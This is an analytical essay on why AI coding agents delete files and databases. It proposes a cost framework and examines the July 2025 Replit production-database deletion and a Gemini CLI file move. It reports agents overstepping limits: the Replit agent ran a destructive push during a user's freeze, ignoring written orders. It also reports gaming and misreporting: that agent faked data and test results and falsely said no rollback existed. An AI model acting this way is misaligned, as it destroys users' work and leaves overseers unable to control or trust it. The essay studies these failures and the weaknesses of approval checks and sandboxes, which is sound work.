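# Why AI Coding Agents Delete Databases and Files: Misjudged Harm, Misjudged Probability or Discounted Instructions

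## How a coding agent comes to delete something, and three ways its judgement can fail

A coding agent is a language model that runs shell commands, edits files and calls online services in a loop until it has finished a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Programmers use them for jobs such as fixing a bug, changing the layout of a database or putting a new version of a website online. This work often involves deleting things, because software projects collect old branches, caches and test data. Most of these deletions are harmless, but in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Since then, users of several other agents have lost databases, servers and home directories.

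"Production" is the live system that customers use, and "staging" is a copy for testing. Wiping a staging database is routine, but wiping the production one can stop a business, even though the two commands may differ by a single word.

Three kinds of mistake could cause such a loss. An agent makes a *stakes error* when it knows what an action may destroy but underestimates how bad that loss would be. It makes a *probability error* when it underestimates the chance that the action will destroy something people want to keep, often because it has a false belief about the system, such as mistaking the production database for the staging copy. A *discounted instruction* is an order or limit from the user that the agent saw but gave too little weight. These mistakes need different remedies. For example, teaching a model that customer data is valuable won't stop an agent from deleting a database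 it believes is an empty test copy.

The companies that build these agents sort the cases in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates "honest mistakes", in which the agent misunderstands how far an action's effects reach, from "overeager" behaviour, in which it understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic's example of an honest mistake is an agent that thinks a shared resource exists only for tests, which is a probability error. Overeager behaviour is harder to classify, because an agent that deletes something that was in the way may have ignored an order or may have thought that nobody would miss it.

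### From a proposed command to a real one

The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's message. The model replies either with an answer for the user or with a request to use a tool, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies to the user, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

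That growing prompt is therefore the model's only source of information about a particular machine. If no command has listed a folder's contents and nobody has described them, the model can only guess what is in it.

OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes two kinds of limit on a coding agent's commands. The sandbox restricts what the commands can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a user's own computer can write only inside the current project and has no network access. Users can switch off both the sandbox and approval requests, a combination Codex labels "danger-full-access". Every command then runs immediately with the full permissions of the user's account. The nearest equivalent in Claude Code is `bypassPermissions`. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends this setting only for isolated containers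 and virtual machines, and current versions still ask before running a command that would remove the user's home directory or the root of the file system.

Many people use these settings anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Where prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. Most of those commands were presumably fine, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 143 times (13.6%), and their detection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing human approval with an automated check, and the testers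 had no code of their own at risk, so real users may do somewhat better. Even at several times that rate, though, most dangerous commands would get through, and preventing damage would often depend on the model's own judgement.

Sandboxes also have gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the shell tool that comes with Codex but not add-on tools from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits. A sandbox on a laptop does not protect a cloud database if the agent has network access and a valid credential, because the deletion takes place on the hosting company's computers.

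### Why there may be no undo

Dragging a file to the trash only moves it, but the shell command `rm` skips the trash, and `git clean -f` removes only files that the version-control system Git has no copy of. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) lists many more commands that delete permanently, including `aws s3 rm`, which removes stored objects from Amazon's cloud, and `terraform destroy`, which takes down the servers and databases described in a configuration file. A cloud service may also accept a deletion through an API call, a short message from one program to another. A person using the service's website might have to type the database's name into a warning box first, but a program sending the request may not have to do this.

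Whether anyone can reverse a deletion depends more on the circumstances than on the command. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An `rm` is therefore easy to reverse if the file's current contents are in Git, but permanent if no other copy exists. A backup that only the hosting company's staff can reach fails the second condition. Restoring a good backup can also do damage. In the paper's experiments, replacing a whole file with its saved version erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime.

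Waghmare and Sufi are right to treat reversibility separately from severity. Deleting a scratch file that has no copy is irreversible but harmless, while losing a hospital's booking system for two days does harm even though the system is restored.

When judging an agent's decision, an action counts as *irreversible* if the agent knows of no way to undo it at the time, even if the loss later proves temporary. An agent that wipes a table without knowing of a backup has taken the same risk whether or not an engineer finds a forgotten copy the next morning. Likewise, an agent that has tested a backup before deleting the original may have acted sensibly, even if a fire destroys the backup that night.

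### A rule for when to check

Some developers already give their agents a rule of thumb. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user message, which puts it in words: pausing to confirm costs little, while an unwanted action can cost a great deal. Under that prompt the model must by default ask before destructive operations such as deleting files or dropping database tables, although a user can tell it to work more autonomously. The same comparison of costs gives a more general rule. In symbols, deleting without checking is reasonable only if

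**p × L + w × F < c**

Here p is the chance that the action destroys something wanted, and L is the loss if it does. F is 1 if the user has forbidden the action and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight, in dollars, that the agent gives to such an order. c is the cost of stopping to check or ask.

Suppose an agent is short of disk space and finds an old-looking database. There is a 5% chance that someone still needs it, losing it would cost $100,000, and asking the user would take about $5 worth of time. Nobody has forbidden anything, so F is 0. The expected loss from deleting the database is 5% of $100,000, or $5,000, which is a thousand times the cost of asking, so the agent should ask. With these stakes, it should ask unless the chance that someone still needs the database is below 1 in 20,000.

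An agent can make a probability error or a stakes error here. It makes a probability error if it puts p at 0.001%, perhaps because it infers from the word "old" in the name that the database is abandoned. The expected loss then comes to $1, and it deletes the database. It makes a stakes error if it has p right but puts L at $50, perhaps because it thinks a script could regenerate the records in minutes. The expected loss then comes to $2.50, and it again deletes the database.

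### When the user has said no

The term w × F matters most when the agent's own estimate favours going ahead. Suppose an agent has checked carefully and has good grounds for an expected loss of only $1. If no order forbids it, deleting is fine. Now suppose the user has written "don't delete anything until I'm back". A sensible w is large, say $1,000, because the user may know things the agent does not, and because a limit is of little use to the user if the agent ignores it whenever it feels confident. The total is then $1,001, so the agent should wait. An agent with a w of $2 gets a total of $3, which is still below $5, so it deletes. It has discounted the instruction, meaning that it registered the order but gave it almost no weight.

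A different agent might have a w of $1,000 and still delete, because it takes F to be 0. It may think that a freeze on "code" leaves out the database, or that the order applied only to the previous task. The two cases look identical from outside, but the second agent has misread the order, and raising w would not help, since $1,000 times zero is zero. Anthropic found the opposite error, seeing permission where none was given, in the automated check that can stand in for a human approver in Claude Code. The check let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the check accepted this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history.

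Sometimes the order is no longer in the model's context. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may leave out an order the user typed hours earlier. An agent that loses an order this way has not discounted it in the sense used here. Anthropic warns that its automated check can lose a user's stated limit in the same way, and recommends a "deny rule" to anyone who wants a hard guarantee. The harness enforces deny rules itself, so the command fails whatever the model's p, L and w.

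In other cases, no instruction ruled out the deletion. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning perhaps only those on the user's own machine. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that three of four agents given the same harmless request to tidy up a project destroyed a file named `.env.old`; files with such names often hold old settings and passwords. No agent in these examples broke an explicit order, so F was 0 and something else must have gone wrong. Anthropic's check treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so in effect F starts at 1 and the user has to lower it.

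An order such as a freeze also gives the agent reason to think that the data matters and that somebody is relying on it, so the agent should raise its estimates of both p and L. An agent that discounts the order will tend to misjudge p and L too, which makes the three errors harder to tell apart in practice than in theory.

### Telling the errors apart

When no order applies, the agent's choice depends only on the product p × L. The agent that put p at 0.001% and the agent that put L at $50 both deleted the same database with the same command. An agent that was moderately wrong about both, with p at 0.1% and L at $1,000, would have done the same, so we can't tell from the deletion alone which of these errors led to it.

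An agent can also misjudge the cost c. Even if it estimated p and L correctly, it would go ahead if it acted as though asking the user a question cost $6,000. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that training which rewards finished tasks also selects for a bias towards acting, and an agent with that bias would overestimate c whenever it considered pausing. They don't test this directly, but it is a possible explanation for any case where an agent clearly knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

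Other evidence can help identify which judgement failed. The reasoning trace, the text that a model writes to itself before acting, may contain a line such as "this is only test data", which suggests an error in p, or "we can easily rebuild this", which suggests an error in L. It is hard to know how far to trust such text. The record of commands is more reliable. If an agent listed the contents of a database, saw live customer records and deleted them anyway, a false belief about the target is a poor explanation.

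Skipped checks also provide evidence about an agent's estimates. Asking the user might cost $5, but listing the contents of a folder takes a second and costs perhaps a cent. When that listing would settle the question, c is one cent, and neither of the mistaken agents above should have deleted without checking, since their own estimates of the expected loss were $1 and $2.50. An agent would have to put the expected loss below one cent to skip a one-cent check. Yet *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports from manual inspection of its test runs that coding agents tend to act before checking the project's files. Either their estimates are far too low or something else leads them to skip the checks. Replays, in which researchers rerun the same decision with one factor changed, can test p and L separately.

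### The possibility that there was no estimate

Perhaps the agent never weighed anything. A language model produces text that fits what came before, and in the millions of command sequences it trained on, a report of a full disk very often comes just before a command that deletes something. An agent could repeat that pattern with nothing inside it corresponding to p or L. If so, "misjudged" means only that the agent acted as if its estimate were very low. Economists similarly infer how much a shopper values an apple from what the shopper buys.

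Some test results fit this account. Ji and colleagues gave agents the same operations twice, once worded as affecting a small, contained system and once as affecting a shared or production system where nobody could reverse a mistake. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs in the contained case and 64.0% in the dangerous one, a smaller drop than we would expect if they were tracking L. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, tested 20 models on risky decisions and found that the most frequent route to an unsafe action was a trace with no sign of recognising the risk, followed by simply carrying out the request. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) offers an earlier hint from gambling tasks, in which five models reliably picked the option with the best expected return but barely changed the size of their bets as the level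 of risk changed.

This evidence doesn't settle whether agents estimate the risk before deleting something. An agent that did estimate it, but always put p near zero, would also respond much the same way however great the danger, because p multiplied by L would stay small even when L was large. Ji and colleagues varied only the wording of the request, and the models they tested included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. A model may also register a risk without mentioning it in its trace. Shang and colleagues also found that frontier models generally took unsafe actions less often when they evaluated the risk in their traces, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models never weigh consequences. Most likely, models sometimes weigh a deletion and sometimes delete without weighing it. The no-estimate explanation is strongest when an agent deleted something in passing, without comment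 or checks, and weakest when it reasoned in its trace about whether to delete.

### Recklessness and negligence

Lawyers distinguish between running a known risk and failing to notice one. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many US states have drawn on for their criminal laws, says that a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if he or she "should be aware" of such a risk but is not. In both cases, the person's conduct must deviate grossly from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation.

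To be reckless, a risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the reporter to the Code, who explained that someone pursuing a proper purpose may create even a substantial risk without being reckless, and gave surgery as his example. In terms of the rule above, a large p × L makes a risk substantial, and a small c is a strong reason to call it unjustifiable. A surgeon often has no safer option, but an agent that could have asked a question at a cost of five dollars had one.

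An agent that notes in its trace that it has found no backup, then drops the table, fits the description of recklessness. One that mistakes production for staging, when a single command would have shown the difference, fits the description of negligence. If the database was mislabelled in a way that would have fooled any careful engineer, the agent was neither reckless nor negligent, however large the loss. Discounting an instruction is usually closer to recklessness, because the warning was in the prompt, but sincerely misreading one is closer to negligence. A stakes error could be either, depending on how much of the danger the agent had grasped.

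The Code applies to people and, where relevant, to corporations, so these terms apply to software only by analogy and imply no guilt. They also require different evidence. Negligence is judged against an outside standard, so an observer can diagnose it from the commands, the instructions in force and the available checks, even if the model made no estimate. Recklessness requires awareness, and most of the evidence of a coding agent's awareness is text the model wrote.

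## Replit, July 2025: a production database deleted during a code freeze

Most of the public evidence about the Replit deletion is screenshots of what the agent wrote after its user asked what it had done. The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. In July 2025 he set out to make a commercial app in 30 days by "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and having an AI agent write the code. He chose Replit, a website where an agent writes, tests and hosts an app, and posted about the trial on X as he went. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

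### The days before the deletion

The agent was unreliable well before it deleted anything. *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that by day four, 13 July, it was rewriting the app unasked, overwriting the database with invented people and producing fake reports. It had also built a fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes a post from 17 July, day eight, in which Lemkin complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". It had covered up bugs with fake data and misreported a unit test, an automated check of one small piece of code. He made it write an apology to Replit's staff and found half-truths in that too.

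The agent invented the people before it deleted the database, so they can't have been a cover for the deletion. Some retellings reverse this order, including SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), in which the agent deletes the database and then invents reports and users to hide it. The agent did make two false statements after the deletion. It said the unit tests had passed, which Lemkin believed until a batch job failed, according to Athrappully's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (2025). It also said nobody could restore the data.

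The best-known number in the story, Lemkin's eleven warnings to the agent, may also belong to the earlier period. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) describes a video in which Lemkin talked about a database of 4,000 fictional people and said he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". "This" could well mean inventing people. A later write-up, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, says instead that the eleven warnings were about the code freeze. Lemkin certainly repeated the freeze instruction, but the count of eleven is weak evidence of how often.

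### The command and the empty database

Lemkin reported the loss on 18 July. In his post, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he wrote that he had gone back to Replit early the previous day "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". By the end of that day he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages, and then the agent deleted the production database. By his account, the deletion happened late on 17 July, although many reports give 18 July, the date of the post.

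In a message quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that the database had appeared empty and that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. It had thought this "safe" because Drizzle reported "No changes detected". Drizzle is a programming tool that keeps the definitions of an app's database tables in the app's code. A push changes the database to match those definitions, according to OpenReplay. If the code no longer defines a table, a push can remove that table and every row in it. The agent later wrote that the command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones, according to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*. The tables had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

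This explanation doesn't quite make sense. If Drizzle had found no differences between the code and the database, an ordinary push would have changed nothing, and no push could have deleted data from a database that was already empty.

Perhaps the queries were faulty and the records were still there until the push removed them. The agent would then have acted on a false belief that there was nothing to lose, which is a probability error. Or perhaps something had emptied the database earlier and the push did no further harm. In its first message to Lemkin, the agent said that the app had worked when he last logged in and that something had cleared the data since, which fits this second possibility better. In that case, the agent's explanation leaves out the decision that destroyed the records, and we know nothing about what led to it.

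Lemkin may also have lost a database earlier, though the evidence is weak. In a recap of a podcast in which he described his first week with Replit, SaaStr wrote that the AI had "lied" and deleted his entire database. The podcast's producer, 20VC (2025), posted the episode on 17 July at 13:59 UTC, early morning in California and some hours before the deletion that Lemkin reported. But the recap's writer may have added that later deletion afterwards.

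Replit accepts that its agent did the damage. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". His statement doesn't establish which command deleted the records or what information the agent had at the time.

### What the freeze consisted of

Software teams usually freeze their code when a release is near or tests are running, and they can enforce the freeze by locking the shared copy so that the system rejects any change. Lemkin's freeze consisted only of written instructions. He stated it in the chat, and the project's `replit.md`, a file of standing instructions for the agent, contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Another instruction told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. Nothing in Replit would have stopped a command that broke these rules. According to SaaStr's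 account, a true freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture at the time. On 20 July Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze, and by his account the agent broke it again seconds later.

The freeze didn't stop all work either. According to JikGuard's *Bad vibes* (2025), a reposted ZDNET column, Lemkin imposed a freeze and went to bed the night before the deletion. Yet he and the agent spent the next day rewriting core pages. He must have either approved those changes one by one or lifted the freeze and imposed it again. In practice the rule seems to have been "ask first", which an agent could follow only by keeping track of what its user had approved.

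### Ignored, forgotten or misread

The agent may have had the order in its context and given it little weight. The strongest evidence is that Lemkin complained of broken freezes both before the deletion and three days after it. In the later case the order was seconds old, so the agent could hardly have lost it. A single breach might be an accident of wording or memory, but several suggest that the order counted for little against finishing the task. But Lemkin's posts don't show what the agent changed on those other occasions. If it only fixed a typo, for example, that would still be a breach, but it would tell us little about how the same agent would treat a database.

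The freeze instruction may instead have dropped out of the agent's context. SaaStr puts the trial at more than 100 hours of work, far too much to fit in one model's context, so the harness must have dropped or shortened a good deal of it. Lemkin's later advice fits this explanation. In another SaaStr podcast recap, he recommends opening a new window after three requests because by then the agent "goes off the rails", although he blames the model's eagerness to please rather than its memory. A post on Replit's forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, describes months of failing to make the agent remember how its databases were arranged, but this is one person's complaint and concerns facts about a system rather than instructions.

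The line in `replit.md` makes it less likely that the agent had forgotten the instruction, because a harness can reload a file however long the chat becomes. The agent later quoted the line accurately, but it may have reopened the file to answer Lemkin's question, so the quotation doesn't prove that the line was in the prompt when the agent ran the command.

The agent may also have thought the command was outside the freeze. A database push doesn't change any code, so a very literal reading of "code freeze" could allow it. Press reports often call it a "code and action freeze", which would rule that reading out. However, Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows Lemkin using this phrase when he asked the agent whether it had deleted the database, and the agent repeating it in its "yes", which doesn't establish that he had frozen "actions" beforehand. The line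 in `replit.md` is better evidence that the freeze covered databases, since "no more changes" isn't limited to code. An agent that had that line in its prompt could not reasonably have thought a push was exempt. It might still have thought that a day of approved rewriting had ended the freeze, but that would be a poor excuse given the words "explicit permission".

The explanation that the agent gave the order little weight fits the record best, mainly because the breaches kept happening. This may partly overlap with forgetting, since an order followed by days of later messages could still be in the prompt but have less influence on what the model does next.

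### Why the freeze alone does not explain the loss

Even if the agent gave the freeze no weight, it had no reason to run a command that it expected to delete 2,400 live records. The expected loss (the probability of harm, p, times its size, L) would have far outweighed the delay from asking first. The false belief therefore matters, because an agent that took the database to be empty, or took Drizzle's message as proof that the push would do nothing, would have put p close to zero.

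The false belief isn't enough to explain the deletion either. An agent that respected the freeze would have asked before making any change, even one it was sure was harmless. Asking would also have taken little time. In its messages, the agent recalled that Lemkin "immediately" said "No" and "Stop", which suggests that he was at the keyboard and could have answered within seconds. According to a Fast Company interview article, excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he instead returned to the project and found the records gone. Even in that case, waiting for him would have delayed work on a nine-day-old app by only a few hours.

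If the push did the damage, the agent most likely both discounted an instruction and made a probability error, and avoiding either mistake would probably have saved the data. The probability error was also careless. The app had been working not long before, so an empty result meant that either the query was wrong or something had just gone badly wrong with the data. An engineer would avoid writing to the database until the cause was clear.

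There is little sign that the agent misjudged the harm of deleting the database. When Lemkin confronted it, the agent called the loss a business-critical failure and, when he asked for a score, rated its severity 95 out of 100. Replies written afterwards can't show how it valued the records beforehand, but nothing it wrote suggests that it had judged them worthless.

The agent may also have made no estimate at all. Pushing the table definitions is a routine step when an app's tables seem to be missing, and a model could produce that command after an empty result without weighing the consequences. The agent's remark about a "safe" operation is evidence against this if it describes a judgment made before the command ran. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is even harder to use as evidence.

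A full log would settle much of this, but Lemkin published neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events, according to The Stack. The most useful missing item is the query that came back empty, because it would show whether the records were still there. The script behind `db:push` and its full output matter too, because `npm run` starts whatever script a project has stored under the given name. The prompt as the model received it would show whether the freeze instruction was still in it. The database's own records would show when the rows disappeared. Replit could presumably have supplied most of these, and Masad promised a postmortem, but the company's blog post on the subject, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, is about new safety features.

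### The false claim that nothing could be recovered

After the deletion, the agent made the opposite error and overstated the damage. When Lemkin asked whether he could roll the database back, the agent replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune says that he recovered the data himself, while the Fast Company article credits Replit.

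The claim was false when the agent made it. Two months earlier, Replit had launched App History, which saves the state of the database along with the code at every checkpoint. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains that Neon, which hosts the databases, records all changes, typically for up to seven days, and can create a copy of the database as it stood at any moment in that period. Replit's quick-start guide also stated that a rollback reverses database changes.

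The agent exaggerated in other ways. It wrote that it had destroyed "months" of work, though the trial was in its second week (the contact records may have been older). It also said the business's operations were completely down, but The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for a pet project built to test a product.

Masad said the agent made the false claim because it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If so, it was guessing about a system it had no information on, just as it may have guessed that the database was empty. Lemkin said it had lied. Ignorance seems the better explanation, because the claim made the agent's conduct look worse and so makes little sense as concealment.

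The agent's false claim that Replit had no rollback for databases affects how to judge its original decision. If the agent already believed this when it ran the push, it had reason to think the push was irreversible, and so more reason to be careful than the facts warranted. But it may have formed the belief only when Lemkin asked. The claim could also have done lasting damage. Replit's history went back about seven days, so a user who believed the agent might have missed the chance to restore anything. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim.

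### Replit's remedies and the case against the user

Within days, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund and announced several changes. Replit would give each app separate development and production databases, improve its restore function, let the agent consult internal documentation and add a planning mode that would let users talk to the agent without risk to the code.

Critics thought the fault lay mostly with Lemkin. The Stack asked whether an AI agent should have access to production without a staging copy and solid backups, and suggested that he had not read the manual. He also had plenty of warning, because the agent had been adding fake people to his database for days. *Bad vibes* favored stopping the project when the false test results appeared.

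Lemkin answered that he had never given the agent permission to touch production and had not known that it could. Replit's design supports his answer. In announcing the new databases, Replit conceded that apps had until then used "a single database for both development and live customer data", according to an excerpt published by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Lemkin could have kept a copy elsewhere or built the app with dummy records, but he had no separate production database to protect. Replit also advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" to people who can't program, who are the least likely to ask how many databases an app has. In any case, the objection explains only why a bad command could reach live data, not why the agent issued one during a freeze.

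The remedies address different causes. Separating the development and production databases addresses access, since an agent doing development work can no longer reach live records. This works whichever judgement failed, as long as the separation holds. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, but when a user publishes the app, any tables or columns deleted in development are also deleted from production. An agent with a false belief about a table could therefore still cause live data to be deleted, but only if a person then publishes the app.

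Giving the agent documentation is a remedy for ignorance. It fits the false rollback claim well, but would have done little to prevent the push unless the documents also warned against it. Better restores are a remedy for the mistakes agents will go on making, and they reduce the size of the loss (L) rather than its probability. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes how to restore a production database to an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on the Core plan. This works only if the agent can't reach the history, as it could in the PocketOS deletion of April 2026.

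The planning mode is the only one of these changes aimed at the freeze. It prevents the agent from making changes for as long as the user stays in that mode, so it doesn't rely on the agent following a written order. This would help equally against an agent that ignores an order, forgets it or misreads it. But Lemkin had wanted the agent to keep working on some parts of the app and leave the rest alone, which a mode that blocks all changes can't allow. SaaStr concluded that it still would not truly enforce a code freeze. Once the user switches back to building, the agent is again restricted only by instructions in the prompt, and none of Replit's changes was designed to make the model give those instructions more weight.

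## Gemini CLI, July 2025: files moved into a folder that did not exist

Four days after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the text terminal, seemed to destroy a user's files while moving them. The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware who, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, called himself a "curious product manager" rather than a developer. Press reports said the agent had moved his files into a folder that didn't exist, so each file overwrote the one before it.

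The files probably survived. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, a commenter quotes a later GitHub reply in which Gupta says he found them in the root of his C: drive. The agent was still wrong about where it was moving them, and the reported mechanism can sometimes destroy data.

### The session

Gupta was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code and had started Gemini CLI in a test folder on his desktop. Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025) reports that the code was purely experimental and the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gupta asked the agent to rename its current folder "AI CLI experiments" and move all the existing files to "anuraag_xyz project".

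The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, a command to create a folder one level up (`..`), which should have been the desktop. The agent assumed this had worked and ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `*` stands for every file in the current folder. It then found only subfolders left, because `move *` skips them on Windows, and tried to move them separately.

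Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it. According to WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), he then asked the agent to undo what it had done. The agent searched for the files but couldn't find them. It reported that security limits kept it from searching outside the project folder, which was now empty. It also reported that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the loss was irreversible.

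### How a move can overwrite files

Gupta published his own analysis on 25 July, and most reports followed it. He argued that `mkdir` had failed and that `move` had then treated the missing folder's name as a new file name.

Suppose a folder contains `notes.txt`, `app.py` and `data.csv`, and an agent moves them one at a time to `..\project`. If `project` is a folder, all three files end up inside it. If nothing called `project` exists, the first command moves `notes.txt` up one level and renames it `project`. The second gives `app.py` the same name and overwrites the notes. The third does the same with `data.csv`, so only the data remains.

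tldr's *move*, a short guide to the command, confirms the first step, that `move` renames a file when the target isn't an existing folder. The later steps are harder to explain, because Microsoft says in its reference page that `move` asks before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of stored commands) or someone has turned the prompt off. Gupta's analysis cited that page for how `move` handles missing folders, but the page doesn't mention them.

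The agent also used a single command with `*` instead of moving the files one at a time. A commenter in the frontpage copy reports that `move` then stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another commenter says instead that Windows creates the missing folder, which would also keep the files safe. In PowerShell, a newer Windows command shell, `move` is another name for `Move-Item`. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, moving several files to a missing folder gives the first file the folder's name, then produces an error because that name is taken, and the other files aren't overwritten.

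So the files would overwrite one another in turn only if separate commands moved them with the overwrite prompts switched off. An agent could easily write a script that does this, and one commenter suggested that the harness might have split the `*` into single-file commands. But that wouldn't explain what happened next.

### Where the files probably went

If the files had overwritten one another, the last one would have been left on the desktop as "anuraag_xyz project", but a commenter who went through the session's output saw no such file. If Windows had refused the move, the files would have stayed where they were, but the agent's listing showed they had gone. The remaining possibility is that `mkdir` created the folder somewhere unexpected and the move worked.

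One developer guessed that the harness reached Gupta's folder through a link stored elsewhere on the computer. In that case `*` would match his files, but `..` would lead to the folder containing the link instead of to the desktop. The files were found in the root of C:, which fits this guess, though nobody seems to have established why the path led there.

Gupta conceded in his reply that the problem was "not nearly as severe" as he had first reported. He had also said in his analysis that he wrote it with help from AI and knew almost nothing about the Windows command line. The claim that `mkdir` failed was therefore the agent's guess, which a second AI-assisted analysis elaborated and journalists then repeated.

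The correction is less widely known than the original story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* still describes a permanent deletion in which all but one file was overwritten, and the OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) lists irreversible data loss. A count of deletions based on such databases would therefore include this incident.

### A false belief, and no order to ignore

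Gupta had asked for the move and forbidden nothing, so the agent can't have discounted an instruction. It did take files out of the project folder, and one commenter argued that users should only ask coding agents to change things inside it, but Gupta evidently expected the new folder to be on his desktop, since he looked for it there. The agent didn't disobey him by choosing that location, although his wording also allowed a folder inside the project, which would have been safer because the agent's file tools could have inspected it.

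There's no sign of a stakes error either. The agent may have undervalued the files, but the move can be explained without assuming that. An agent that believed it knew where the folder was would put p near zero and move the files, however valuable they were.

The remaining explanation is a probability error. The press reported that the agent wrongly believed the folder existed, but more likely the folder did exist and the agent was wrong about where it was. Either mistake explains the whole episode without any disregard for Gupta's wishes, whereas the Replit deletion is hard to explain unless the agent disregarded the freeze.

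The agent had treated the move as safe, but it then overstated the loss by declaring the files permanently gone when it had only failed to find them. Replit's agent had made a similar mistake when it said that nobody could restore the database.

### What the missing check shows

Gupta faulted the agent for not doing a "read-after-write" check, which means looking at the result of a change before relying on it. The agent also didn't list the contents of the desktop, which would have been another quick check. Does this mean it thought the files hardly mattered?

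Skipping the check that `mkdir` had created the folder may have been reasonable by the agent's own estimate of the risk. Suppose the files were worth $500 and the agent put the chance of an unnoticed `mkdir` failure at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss would then be half a cent. Most programmers wouldn't check either, because `mkdir` normally prints an error when it fails.

The estimate of 1 in 100,000 was probably too low for an agent, though. A programmer usually knows which folder the terminal is in, but an agent has only the information the harness passes on. One commenter had used coding tools in which the model couldn't detect whether a terminal command had failed. If the real chance of trouble was 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was 50 cents and the check was worth making. The skipped check is better evidence that the agent overestimated the reliability of its commands than that it undervalued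 the files.

Adding a backslash to the end of the destination folder's name would also have been an easy safeguard. When a commenter tried moving a file to a missing folder this way, Windows gave an error saying it couldn't find the path and moved nothing. Microsoft uses the same final backslash in its example of moving a group of files. An agent that had considered that the folder might be missing would have had little reason to leave the backslash off, even if it placed little value on the files. Perhaps the agent didn't know about this behaviour, but it may also never have considered the risk, and so made no estimate of it.

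The more likely fault is that `..` led to the wrong place, and neither the backslash nor the most obvious check would have caught that. Listing `"..\anuraag_xyz project"` would have led to the same wrong place and found a folder there. The agent needed to check another way, such as by listing the desktop using its full path. This is a general problem with telling agents to verify their work, because a check that relies on the same false assumption as the action will pass.

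### Errors that start several steps earlier

The `move` command would have looked fine to someone reviewing it alone. The trouble began when the agent didn't check the result of the `mkdir` before it. Every later command made sense if the folder was where the agent thought it was.

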